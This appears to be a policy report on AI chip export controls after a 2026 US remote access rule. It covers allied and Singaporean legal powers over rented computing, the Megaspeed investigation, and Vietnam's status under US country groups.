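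China objected in July as Congress moved to add the three measures to the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as an escalation in the technology rivalry. In April, China had issued regulations that allow it to forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign laws it considers improper. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by following an American ban. Just Security argues that matching controls would solve this problem, because ASML would be obeying Dutch law and Washington would no longer need the foreign direct product rule. But Beijing could still retaliate against the Netherlands, especially if the Dutch had acted to meet an American deadline.

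## Can partner governments control rented computing under their own laws?

Most American allies could require licences to export AI chips, but few could use their export laws to stop a data centre on their territory from renting chips to a Chinese company. Those laws cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, and a rental may send none of these abroad. The European Union has come closest to controlling rented computing, through its sanctions on Russia. Similar sanctions on Chinese companies would need the consent of all 27 member states.

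### What allied export laws allow

Allen and Goldston (2025) compared American powers with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They found that all five national governments could put advanced chips on a control list without waiting for a multilateral regime. None had a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or a list of restricted companies as broad as the American Entity List.

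Allied controls on end use were also narrower, covering weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and, in the EU, cyber-surveillance. No government in the survey had a power like the later remote access rule, which applies even if a Chinese customer is training an AI shopping assistant.

Without a foreign direct product rule, companies can avoid an export control by moving production to another country. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to send South Korea certain chemicals used in chip-making. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. Similarly, a European or Japanese cloud company could buy its servers in Taiwan and install them in Malaysia, where its home government's export law would place few limits on who could rent them.

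The EU has changed its rules most since the survey. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation has a common control list, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, used to copy from the four multilateral regimes. Article 9 lets each member state control further items for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands did with ASML's machines. Article 10 lets member states require licences for items on another member state's list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published an updated collection of these national lists in July. But the lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

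In November 2025 the European Commission added a "500 series" to the EU's common control list, for items that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Commission had suggested in a 2024 white paper that it could do this by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law (Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*). It waited until every member state had accepted the extra commitments (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, 2025).

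The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists new entries for certain integrated circuits and computers that contain them, similar to the American categories 3A090 and 4A090. Whether an Nvidia chip needs a European licence depends on the technical limits in those entries. The software company AEB reports in *Check your material master* that a further update expanded the list of integrated circuits on 20 November 2026, the day after the remote access rule took effect.

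These entries control chips leaving the EU, so they do little about a data centre inside it. Most dual-use goods can move between member states without a licence, so a German supplier could generally send servers to ByteDance's data centres in Finland without applying for one. National governments also decide on licence applications for exports outside the EU, and Allen and Goldston point out that these governments could approve every application.

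The Netherlands and Germany have both imposed their own export controls, but neither country singles out China. A Dutch minister called the country's policy "country-neutral" in 2023, and German officials told CSIS that only sanctions could target a particular country. Germany's national list contained 20 items not covered by the multilateral regimes at the time of the survey. The Netherlands revised its national controls in November 2025 to fit the new EU list.

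Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets it control goods whose export would "obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security", and it used that power for chip-making equipment in 2023. Its list of restricted end users focuses on weapons of mass destruction. The trade ministry added 42 organisations to that list in January 2025 and planned a separate list for military users. In October 2025 Japan also widened its controls on unlisted goods that could help make conventional weapons.

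Until August 2024, South Korea's government could add an item to its export control list only if a multilateral regime had agreed on it. An amendment that month also allowed it to follow "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which would cover an agreement among a smaller group of countries. As of March 2025, the government had not used this power for advanced chip technology. Its list of barred parties follows United Nations sanctions, so it is poorly suited to restricting an ordinary Chinese AI company.

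In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted entities. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston knew of no ally that had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI or chip companies. Taiwan could have a large effect on rentals elsewhere because its factories make most advanced AI chips and assemble many of the servers. It bases its dual-use list on the EU's, so the new European chip entries could eventually apply in Taiwan too. Taiwan could then use the export licence for a server bound for Johor to limit who rents it.

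### Why a rental is rarely an export

British government guidance comes closest to a direct answer. *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, last updated in March 2021, describes a "Company H" that lets people use its controlled aircraft design software as an online service. Using the software does not require a licence, but downloading the results abroad may require one if they contain controlled technology.

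A company that rents AI chips usually brings its own programs, so it receives even less from the provider than Company H's users do. Under the guidance, a British licence is also unnecessary when someone abroad uploads controlled technology to a British server that later sends it on. A Shanghai company could therefore send its own code to a data centre in London and retrieve it without a British licence. Whether the finished model needs a licence might be a separate question if its weights contained controlled technology.

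British controls also depend on where the recipient is, and generally ignore nationality. If a Shanghai company's London subsidiary rented chips in Manchester, nothing would leave the country. Transfers within Britain need a licence only if they concern weapons of mass destruction abroad. Under the American headquarters test, the same subsidiary counts as Chinese. British guidance makes the owner of controlled technology responsible for compliance and exempts the cloud provider, so an ordinary provider has no duty to find out who ultimately owns its customer.

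EU law is less settled. The Dual-Use Regulation covers software and technology sent electronically, and its preamble calls for general licences or "harmonised interpretations" for transmissions to a cloud (EUR-Lex). But companies still disagree with some national authorities about what counts as an export. The technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2021) complained that countries inside and outside the EU treated online software differently. In *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, again asked the Commission to say what an export is and who the exporter is.

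Under DIGITALEUROPE's *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), giving a customer access to a hosted service would not be an export as long as the customer did not download the software or see its underlying code. That matches the British position, but it is a request from companies that sell cloud services and has no official force. Even if the Commission decided that online access to controlled software was an export, the rule might not cover chip rentals, because a provider could still rent out chips without software and leave the customer to install its own.

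Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act controls goods and technologies under separate provisions. A data centre in Osaka that only rents chips to a customer in Shanghai exports no goods, and the password and publicly available tools the customer receives seem unlikely to count as controlled technology. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act also covers strategic goods and technologies, so a simple rental there appears to fall outside it for the same reasons.

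South Korea and Taiwan have other laws that protect their chip industries' know-how. South Korean companies need approval to export technologies on a national list, and Taiwan restricts travel to China by some engineers. But a customer who rents an Nvidia chip gets computing power without learning how to make the chip.

Taiwan has already had trouble with services delivered across borders entirely over a network. In August 2024, a study by a government-funded institute found that Taiwanese engineers were working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain. Bitmain used their help and Taiwanese manufacturing to design and build controlled AI chips without moving any of the engineers to China.

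### Technical assistance and military end use

A government could try to treat renting out computing as technical assistance. EU law defines this broadly, as technical support such as repairs, development and testing, or "any other technical service". A provider whose engineers help a customer set up a training run might fit that description. It is less clear whether a provider that only supplies a login would.

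The EU restricts technical assistance only if it relates to weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for unlicensed military goods. Britain requires licences for assistance with weapons of mass destruction. EU member states may adopt stricter rules, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists them. To cover ordinary commercial AI training, a government would need to add it to the list of restricted uses and state that supplying computing power counts as assistance.

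Allen and Goldston are more optimistic about existing law. In 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction, and restricted what American citizens and companies could do there. Allies could reinterpret their own controls on services in the same way, and Allen and Goldston see the allies' refusal as a political choice. Allied officials told CSIS that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they had used existing laws to impose restrictions they once thought would require new laws.

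This argument is weaker for rented computing. Advanced chip factories are few and easy to identify, and engineers who work in one know what it makes, but a cloud provider often cannot tell what its customers are training. A government that treated every large training run as potential weapons work would be interpreting its law very broadly, and providers could challenge that interpretation in court.

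Another possible tool is a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has been told by the government that they are intended for a forbidden use. The EU's military version applies when the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo. It would be hard to use against a Malaysian company that buys European servers and rents them to the Chinese army, because Malaysia is not under an embargo. It also would not cover servers already installed in Europe, because nobody is exporting them.

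It isn't clear that the EU control covers China. European leaders declared an arms embargo on China in a 1989 political statement, but the regulation refers to embargoes with a firmer legal basis. Britain has explicitly applied its military end-use control to China since 2022.

A catch-all control on rentals would need legislation that covered the use of installed chips and took account of the final customer. In 2021 the EU added to its controls a use that no multilateral regime covers, cyber-surveillance, but that reform began with a review in 2011 and took ten years. The Commission ran another consultation from July to October 2026 on whether the dual-use regulation was still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Governments that want to control rentals could propose doing so in any reform that follows.

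### Sanctions on services

Sanctions are a more direct route because they can ban a service even if no controlled item moves. Since 2022 the EU has barred European companies from providing a growing range of services to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. It banned IT consultancy in October 2022 and added some business and industrial design software in December 2023. Microsoft then began to cut Russian companies off from cloud products. In October 2025 the EU extended its restrictions to AI and high-performance computing services, which is very close to a ban on renting AI chips.

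EU sanctions apply to European companies wherever they operate, so a French cloud provider would have to follow them at a data centre in Johor, but a Malaysian provider next door would not. The EU's sanctions on Russia focus on companies established in Russia. To match the American headquarters test, sanctions on China would also need to cover a Shanghai company's subsidiaries in Singapore and Europe.

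The legal powers exist, but one government can block their use. China also matters far more to European exporters than Russia does, receiving 25% of EU dual-use exports by value, the largest share of any country, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts* (2026). Member states refused 487 dual-use transactions over the same period. A ban on named Chinese companies with military links would probably be easier to agree on than one covering every company headquartered in China.

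Britain and Japan have also banned some professional services to Russia, so both have a legal basis for sanctions of this kind. Either could act without the consent of 26 other governments. Each would still need a new measure that named the Chinese customers, defined the computing service and set a threshold, and would have to justify it on national security or foreign policy grounds.

### Licensing the data centre

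A government could also regulate data centres themselves, allowing them to operate only if they check their customers and ask for approval before renting large amounts of computing to certain companies. This would cover chips already installed, chips from any country, and rentals to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. Singapore, Malaysia and other host countries could do the same under their own laws.

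Most governments would need a new statute to control rented computing. EU cybersecurity law already makes cloud and data centre companies register and report serious incidents, but it does not let officials decide which customers those companies may serve. A licensing law would have to define a restricted customer and a threshold, give inspectors access to usage records, and set penalties. It would also have to say what happens to existing contracts, which BIS handled with a 90-day deadline.

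Enforcement would need staff as well as legal powers. The United States allocated $222.4 million to BIS for the 2024 fiscal year, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office in 2025. Allen and Goldston still consider BIS underfunded. Export officials are used to examining goods and shipping papers. To police rentals, they would have to trace company ownership and read computer logs.

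The table combines the CSIS findings with later changes and British law. In *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Pillsbury expected Britain to adopt controls similar to the EU's 500 series.

| Government | Can it list chips outside the multilateral regimes? | Can it restrict named companies? | What services can it control? | Likeliest route to controlling rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
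| European Union | Yes, and it has listed some | Through sanctions | Help with weapons and some military uses; others through sanctions | Unanimous sanctions, or a change to the Dual-Use Regulation |
| Netherlands | Yes | Through EU sanctions | Same as the EU | EU action or a national data centre law |
| Germany | Yes | Through EU sanctions | Same as the EU | EU action or a national data centre law |
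| Britain | Yes | Through sanctions | Help with weapons of mass destruction; others through sanctions | New sanctions or a data centre law |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, mainly over weapons of mass destruction | Help with weapons of mass destruction; others through sanctions | New sanctions or a data centre law |
| South Korea | Yes, alongside partner countries | Yes, following UN sanctions | Help with weapons of mass destruction | A new law |
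| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, including Huawei and SMIC | None under its export control law | Conditions on server exports; a new law for local data centres |

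## What does Singapore control, and what has it offered Washington?

Singapore controls exports of military and dual-use goods, but its export control law probably does not stop a data centre from renting chips to a foreign customer. The government does not enforce American export controls, but it does prosecute people suspected of lying to suppliers to get servers. In November 2026 it offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use AI chips. By 1 December the two governments had agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology, but had not announced an exemption from the new licence requirement.

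### What the Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers

Singapore's main export control law, the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002), came into force in January 2003. Section 4A lets a minister list any military or dual-use goods or technology by order. Singapore can therefore control an item before a multilateral regime does, although in practice it follows other governments' lists. According to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), the list that took effect on 1 December 2025 is based on Wassenaar's 2024 munitions list and the EU's 2024 list of dual-use items.

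Singapore's control list has followed the EU's, which gained entries similar to the American categories for AI chips only in November 2025, so Singapore's list probably lacks them. A large AI server might still fall under an older entry for fast computers, which uses the 64-bit measure that Wassenaar adopted in 2005. If Singapore keeps following the EU, its next update could include the new entries.

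A company needs a permit to export listed goods, but the rules are looser for goods that only pass through. Goods in transit stay on the ship or aircraft that brought them. In transhipment, workers unload the goods and reload them for another country, under shipping papers that name no recipient in Singapore. Items on two shorter lists need a permit for either movement. Other listed goods need one to move between free trade zones, where goods can wait without clearing customs, or to stay in a zone for more than 45 days after arriving by sea or 21 days after arriving by air. A server on the main list that arrives by air on Monday and leaves for Kuala Lumpur on Tuesday might therefore need no permit.

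The Act also covers brokering, which means arranging deals that move goods from one foreign country to another. Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* describes two people who were sentenced under the Act to 9 and 18 months in prison for brokering arms to Syria. But the order that sets out which brokers must register covers only certain military goods, so a trader in Singapore who arranges for AI servers to go from Taiwan to Malaysia would normally be outside it.

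A catch-all provision covers unlisted goods and technology if a company knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. The provision would rarely apply to commercial AI.

Exporting listed goods without a permit can bring up to two years in prison for a first offence. The maximum fine is S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, so it could reach S$300 million for S$100 million of servers.

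### Would it cover a rented chip?

The Act's rules on intangible transfers come closest to covering remote access. A company "transmits" technology if it sends the technology abroad electronically, or makes it available on a computer in Singapore so that someone in another country can reach it. If a company put listed design software on a server in Singapore and let engineers in Shanghai log in, it would probably need a permit, even if they downloaded nothing. British guidance is more lenient about software that customers only use online.

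A customer who rents computing power, however, receives little that the Act counts as technology, which it defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use goods, including software. "Use" includes operating the goods, so a prosecutor might argue that login details and instructions count as technology for operating a chip. That argument would be weak, and the technology would also have to be on the control list.

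The Act also has no equivalent of the American headquarters test, so it is even less likely to cover a rental to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore. To control rentals, Singapore would probably need a new law or a licensing system for data centres.

### Singapore's policy on other countries' controls

Singapore enforces its own laws and United Nations Security Council measures. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), issued on 12 November, the government said it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". It still expects companies to take those controls into account, and says it does not condone firms that use their association with Singapore to get around them "through fraud or dishonest practices".

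This policy predates the remote access rule. In April 2025, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry published a *Joint Advisory* (2025) on controls for advanced chips and AI. They promised firm action against companies that broke Singapore's trade laws, and "appropriate action" over "fraudulent or dishonest practices to evade export controls that they are subject to", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore warns companies about using it to circumvent other nations chip export* (2025).

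Singapore's policy is limited because it focuses on dishonesty. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore openly rents 400 B200s to a firm in Shenzhen without the American licence it now needs. If it has told its suppliers the truth, it has broken American law but apparently no Singaporean one. A company that lied to its supplier by saying it had no Chinese customers could face a fraud investigation.

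Singapore can also impose its own restrictions when it considers the case strong enough. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, Singapore banned exports to Russia of military goods and of listed electronics and computers. Restricting China's access to AI chips would be a much harder decision, because Singapore does far more business with China and China has not launched a comparable invasion.

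### Chips billed to Singapore and chips used there

Few of the AI chips that Nvidia bills in Singapore stay there. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), sales recorded in Singapore made up 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only 1% of Nvidia's chips were in use in the country. If the chips billed in Singapore were about average in price, roughly one in 22 stayed there.

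The gap arises because the buyer's office and the data centre can be in different countries. A multinational may order servers through its Singapore subsidiary and have them shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia or Europe. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. The 22% figure therefore shows how many transactions involve companies in Singapore, not how many chips are smuggled. Staff at those companies may be the ones who tell suppliers where the chips will go.

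The Strategic Goods (Control) Act does little about servers that never enter Singapore, because the buyer exports nothing from the country and the brokering order does not cover the servers. In *Circular 09/2025* (2025), Singapore Customs asked traders for fuller descriptions of goods so that it could see cargo flows more clearly, but this would not reveal servers that never pass through Singapore.

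### The fraud prosecutions

Singapore has used its general criminal law against this trade. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would receive servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud over server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. The most serious offences carry up to 20 years in prison, compared with two years for a first offence of exporting without a permit. The ministry announced no convictions, so the allegations remain unproved.

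Singapore can bring a fraud case without enforcing American law. A server maker subject to American controls asks a buyer where the machines will go and who will use them. If the buyer lies to get the servers, the supplier may be a victim of fraud under Singapore law. Prosecutors have to show that the statement was false and dishonest, but they don't have to show that the servers were on Singapore's control list.

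The remote access rule could make fraud law useful against some rentals. Suppliers now have a strong reason to ask whether a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and a false answer could support a charge. Fraud law would be less useful if the operator answered honestly at the time of purchase and found a Chinese tenant later.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed International shows how much such cases depend on evidence from abroad. The Singapore company rents out computing power in South-East Asia and has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Renting those chips to Chinese companies was generally legal until November 2026, so evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers would not by itself prove an offence.

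Two governments investigated the company separately before they worked together:

- **2024:** The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export control violations.
- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies. They suspected false declarations over server purchases.
- **May 2025:** American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
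- **June 2025:** Nvidia stopped selling to the company. On 24 June, BIS officers inspected it with help from Singapore's authorities, who say this was when they first learned of Washington's interest.

The American dates come from the 16 November statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. If both accounts are right, the two investigations ran in parallel for about four months without Singapore knowing about the American one.

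The servers at issue had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering Singapore's domestic market. Police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To find out, they needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up.

Singapore's police and prosecutors said that Supermicro, an American server maker, had given them only limited cooperation, and they asked American authorities for help in July 2025. Police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from September, but by November 2026 Singapore had received little help. Asked why, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate and said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging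 US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). The Justice Department, which has led the American criminal investigation since the inspection, may have wanted to protect its own case.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. They issued a stern warning, which is not a conviction, for giving inaccurate information during the investigation. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

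Neither government announced charges against Megaspeed in its November statement. The company says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show whether chips are missing, but it would show who used the remaining chips only if the lawyers also examined contracts and usage records.

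### Talks since 16 November

In a joint statement the morning after the American announcement of 16 November, Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and asking American officials about its scope. They also wanted to find ways to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (quoted in AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026).

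Teo made the same case at a conference in San Francisco, where she called for legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. Asked about Megaspeed's effect on relations with Washington, she said people should look at the whole relationship (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). About 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore.

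Local cloud companies have an immediate reason to want an arrangement, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt from the new licence requirement. Garekar calls this a "two-tier operating environment". The rule is already in force. Garekar reported that it would take effect after 90 days, but that grace period covers only existing rentals.

On 17 November Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore if Washington had concerns about how they used their chips. Tham reports that Wong expected some effect on transhipment but thought it manageable. The government cared more about the chips that companies and data centres use in Singapore. Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

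The offer builds on the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed, in which BIS examined goods, documents and compliance with end-use rules. The ministry describes that inspection as voluntary. Singapore is offering Washington more direct access than Britain, Germany and France allowed to their supercomputers in the 1990s. But Wong did not say whether American officials could see usage logs, visit at short notice or inspect a company that objected.

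Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the same day. Teo's ministry announced on 18 November that the two had agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for continued access by users in Singapore. The headline of CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) overstates the outcome, since the two sides had only agreed to work the arrangements out.

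Businesses were still waiting for clarity at the end of November. On 27 November Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government had not confirmed whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) also reports his assurance that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. Helberg announced no exemption, and BIS, which is part of a different department, makes the licensing decisions.

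### What an exemption would require

Singapore could ask the United States to remove it from the list of five countries or to exempt approved companies. Teo's request for "trusted access" and Helberg's reference to "trustworthy entities" both fit the second option better. Such an exemption would resemble the existing one for American companies, and Washington could withdraw approval from one Singaporean operator without penalising the rest. The disadvantage for Singapore is that the US government would have a large say in which Singaporean cloud companies could grow.

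Either kind of exemption might be narrower than its name suggests. A Singaporean bank could buy 500 H100s for its own use without waiting for a licence, but a local cloud provider would still need permission for large rentals to Chinese companies. Removing that requirement would take a separate concession, which Washington has little reason to give.

The two governments would negotiate the terms. Given the purpose of the American rule, Washington would probably want most of the additions in the right-hand column.

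| Subject | What Singapore does or has offered | What an arrangement might add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving Singapore | Permits for listed goods, with exceptions for many goods passing through | AI chips on the control list, with permits even for short stops |
| Chips billed to Singapore but sent elsewhere | Fraud charges against buyers suspected of lying to suppliers | Proof that the chips reached the declared data centre |
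| Cloud customers | Advice to consider other countries' controls | Customer checks that trace the ultimate parent, and records of how much computing each customer uses |
| Inspections | Help when Washington raises a concern | Regular checks, with agreed notice and access to records |
| Evidence | Requests for help from American agencies | Deadlines for replies in both directions |
| Breaches | Penalties for fraud and unlicensed exports | Penalties for forbidden rentals, and a procedure for suspending an operator |

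Singapore could put AI chips on its control list quickly, because the minister only needs to issue an order. Penalising a forbidden rental would be harder. The government could make customer checks a condition of approval for operators that want the exemption, and let BIS cut off those that don't comply. This would not require a new law, but it would leave data centres that do not need new chips largely outside the arrangement.

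An exemption should also depend on where the chips are, since most of those billed to Singapore go elsewhere. Otherwise, a buyer with an office in Singapore might use its approval to obtain chips for a data centre in another country. American officials would want serial numbers to match delivery records.

Washington would also have to help Singapore get evidence. Singapore cannot easily prove that a buyer lied to an American supplier if the supplier will not say what the buyer told it. The two governments already have working contacts. Singapore Customs' *Courses and Events* lists a seminar on export controls that their agencies planned with Japan's trade ministry for September 2026. The Megaspeed case suggests that they also need a formal way to find out when they are investigating the same company.

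### The risk with China

Only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are in Singapore, so the country would probably lose much less if Chinese customers stopped renting them than if its wider relationship with China suffered. China is one of Singapore's largest trading partners, and many Chinese companies use Singapore as a base for international business. Some might leave if Singapore began tracing their ownership and passing the results to Washington.

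Beijing could also use its April 2026 regulations on foreign laws to pressure Singaporean companies. A company with data centres in both Singapore and China could face an American penalty for serving a Chinese customer and a Chinese penalty for refusing. If Singapore's law required the refusal, the company would have a better defence, but Beijing would have more reason to blame Singapore's government.

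Singapore has had a dispute over controlled goods before. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan and held them for about two months. Hong Kong treated the case as a breach of its permit rules by the shipping company, but many analysts saw the seizure as a warning from Beijing about Singapore's military ties with Taiwan.

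The fraud prosecutions carry less of this risk, because Singapore can say it punishes lying whoever the customer is. A law that copied the American headquarters test would be harder to defend as neutral. Singapore could instead require data centres to identify every large customer, regardless of nationality, and to answer suppliers' questions about them truthfully. This would give Washington better information for its licensing decisions, and Singapore could still say it was not enforcing another country's export controls.

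## Where do Vietnam, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia stand?

Suppliers need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to any of these four countries. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are covered because they are on BIS's November 2026 list of countries with a high risk of diversion. Vietnam is not on that list, but is covered because it has long been in Country Group D:1, which has its own licence requirement. President Trump said in February 2026 that he would work to get Vietnam off the restricted lists, but BIS does not appear to have acted on this.

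None of the four seems to have a law that stops a data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company. Malaysia has the most specific controls on AI chips that leave the country, but its prime minister has rejected limits on investors from outside the United States.

### Vietnam's place in the American rules

Vietnam is in Country Group D:1 for national security reasons and in D:3 because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Neither listing is an embargo. The United States lifted its arms embargo on Vietnam in 2016, so Vietnam, unlike China, is not in D:5.

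The remote access rule restored the older licence requirements for AI chips sent to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster notes. Because Vietnam is in D:1, a supplier needs a licence to send Nvidia B200s to a Vietnamese university, even if no Chinese customer will ever use them.

The rule ended about 18 months of uncertainty. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the country-based requirement with a worldwide one, and its text stayed in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS's May 2026 guidance confirmed that the earlier requirements still applied. However, the law firm's example is the control on companies headquartered in D:5 countries, which would have been little help to an exporter assessing a Vietnamese buyer.

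Vietnam is now worse off than Malaysia or Singapore in one respect. BIS exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore but not Vietnam. An American cloud company could apparently bring 1,000 B200 chips into Johor, Malaysia, and only have to report it to BIS, but it would need a licence to install the same chips in Hanoi.

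Vietnam is less restricted than China because the headquarters test covers only D:5 countries and Macau. A data centre in Johor can rent 1,000 B200s to a company in Hanoi without triggering the control on rentals. Vietnamese developers who can't get chips at home can therefore still use them abroad, much as Chinese developers did until November. A data centre in Vietnam that wants to rent chips to Chinese companies faces both the control on the destination and the control on the customer.

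The rule's limits on chip designers who use foreign factories also affect Vietnam's hopes of designing advanced chips. Garcia Herrero says these limits apply to designers in China and the four South-East Asian countries on the new list, but BIS's wording covers any place that needs a licence for AI chips, which seems to include Vietnam.

Vietnam's two listings impose a licence requirement, not a ban. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) argues that they "prevent access" to leading AI chips and chip-making tools, and keep Vietnam in low-value work such as packaging and testing. This is probably too strong. The council represents American companies that want to sell there, and the Vietnamese technology company FPT has offered computing on Nvidia H100s in Vietnam since about the start of 2025. D:1 does more harm through slow and uncertain approvals, which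 are a serious problem for a business that has to promise its customers chips by a certain date.

### Trump's promise of February 2026

Trump met To Lam, the head of Vietnam's Communist Party, at the White House on 20 February 2026. Slattery and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump meets Vietnam leader, vows to remove Hanoi from restricted lists* that Trump said he would work to remove Vietnam from the lists of countries with restricted access to advanced American technology. They cite a summary on the Vietnamese government's news site. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, Trump indicated only that he would direct agencies to consider removal.

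Vietnam came to the meeting with large commercial deals. Its airlines had just agreed to buy 90 Boeing aircraft, and the business council puts the agreements signed during the visit at $37.2 billion. On the day of the meeting, Trump announced a new 10% tariff on most imports because the Supreme Court had struck down some of his earlier ones. The ruling made Washington's bargaining position on tariffs less certain, which may have made access to technology more useful to offer.

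As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published a rule removing Vietnam. The Vietnamese government was still asking for one on 11 June and also wanted Washington to drop an investigation into Vietnam's protection of intellectual property, according to *Việt Nam muốn Mỹ chấm dứt điều tra Mục 301* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. The business council had warned in March that technical reviews, consultation between agencies and drafting the rule would probably take many months.

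Cambodia gives some idea of how long a change can take once Washington has decided on it. The White House announced the end of the arms embargo on Cambodia on 26 October 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) then removed the country from D:5 in what it called a "conforming change". Khaosod English's *US removes Cambodia from arms-embargo country list* (2026) reports that the removal took effect on 3 February 2026, 100 days after the announcement, and that Cambodia stayed in D:1. Vietnam had been waiting for 288 days by 5 December, but in Cambodia's case the State Department had already made the main decision and BIS only had to update its own list to match.

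In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) removed the United Arab Emirates from D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, a group of close partners whose buyers can use more licence exceptions. This was a bigger formal upgrade than the one Vietnam wants. But BIS also created a separate approval system for advanced computing at the same time, under which AI chips go only to approved entities (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). BIS cited the country's defence partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect American technology. Vietnam has no such defence partnership, so BIS is unlikely to give it easier access to AI chips than it gave the Emirates.

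### What removal would change

If BIS deleted Vietnam from D:1 and D:3 and changed nothing else, Vietnam would be outside every country group for which AI chip exports need a licence, and outside the list of five. The table shows how this would affect an order of 1,000 B200s for a data centre.

| Who receives the chips | Vietnam now | Vietnam after removal | Singapore or Malaysia now |
|---|---|---|---|
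| An American cloud company with no large Chinese customers | Licence | No licence | No licence, but the shipment must be reported |
| A local company with no large Chinese customers | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| A local company that will rent 400 of the chips to a firm in Shenzhen | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| The subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Licence | Licence | Licence |

The outcome in the second row is the awkward one for Singapore, which has offered to help American officials check on its companies. A Singaporean cloud provider would have to wait for a licence from BIS, while a competitor in Hanoi could order chips without one. The licence requirement would have stopped applying to Vietnam just after it began applying to Singapore, even though Vietnam might not have promised any checks.

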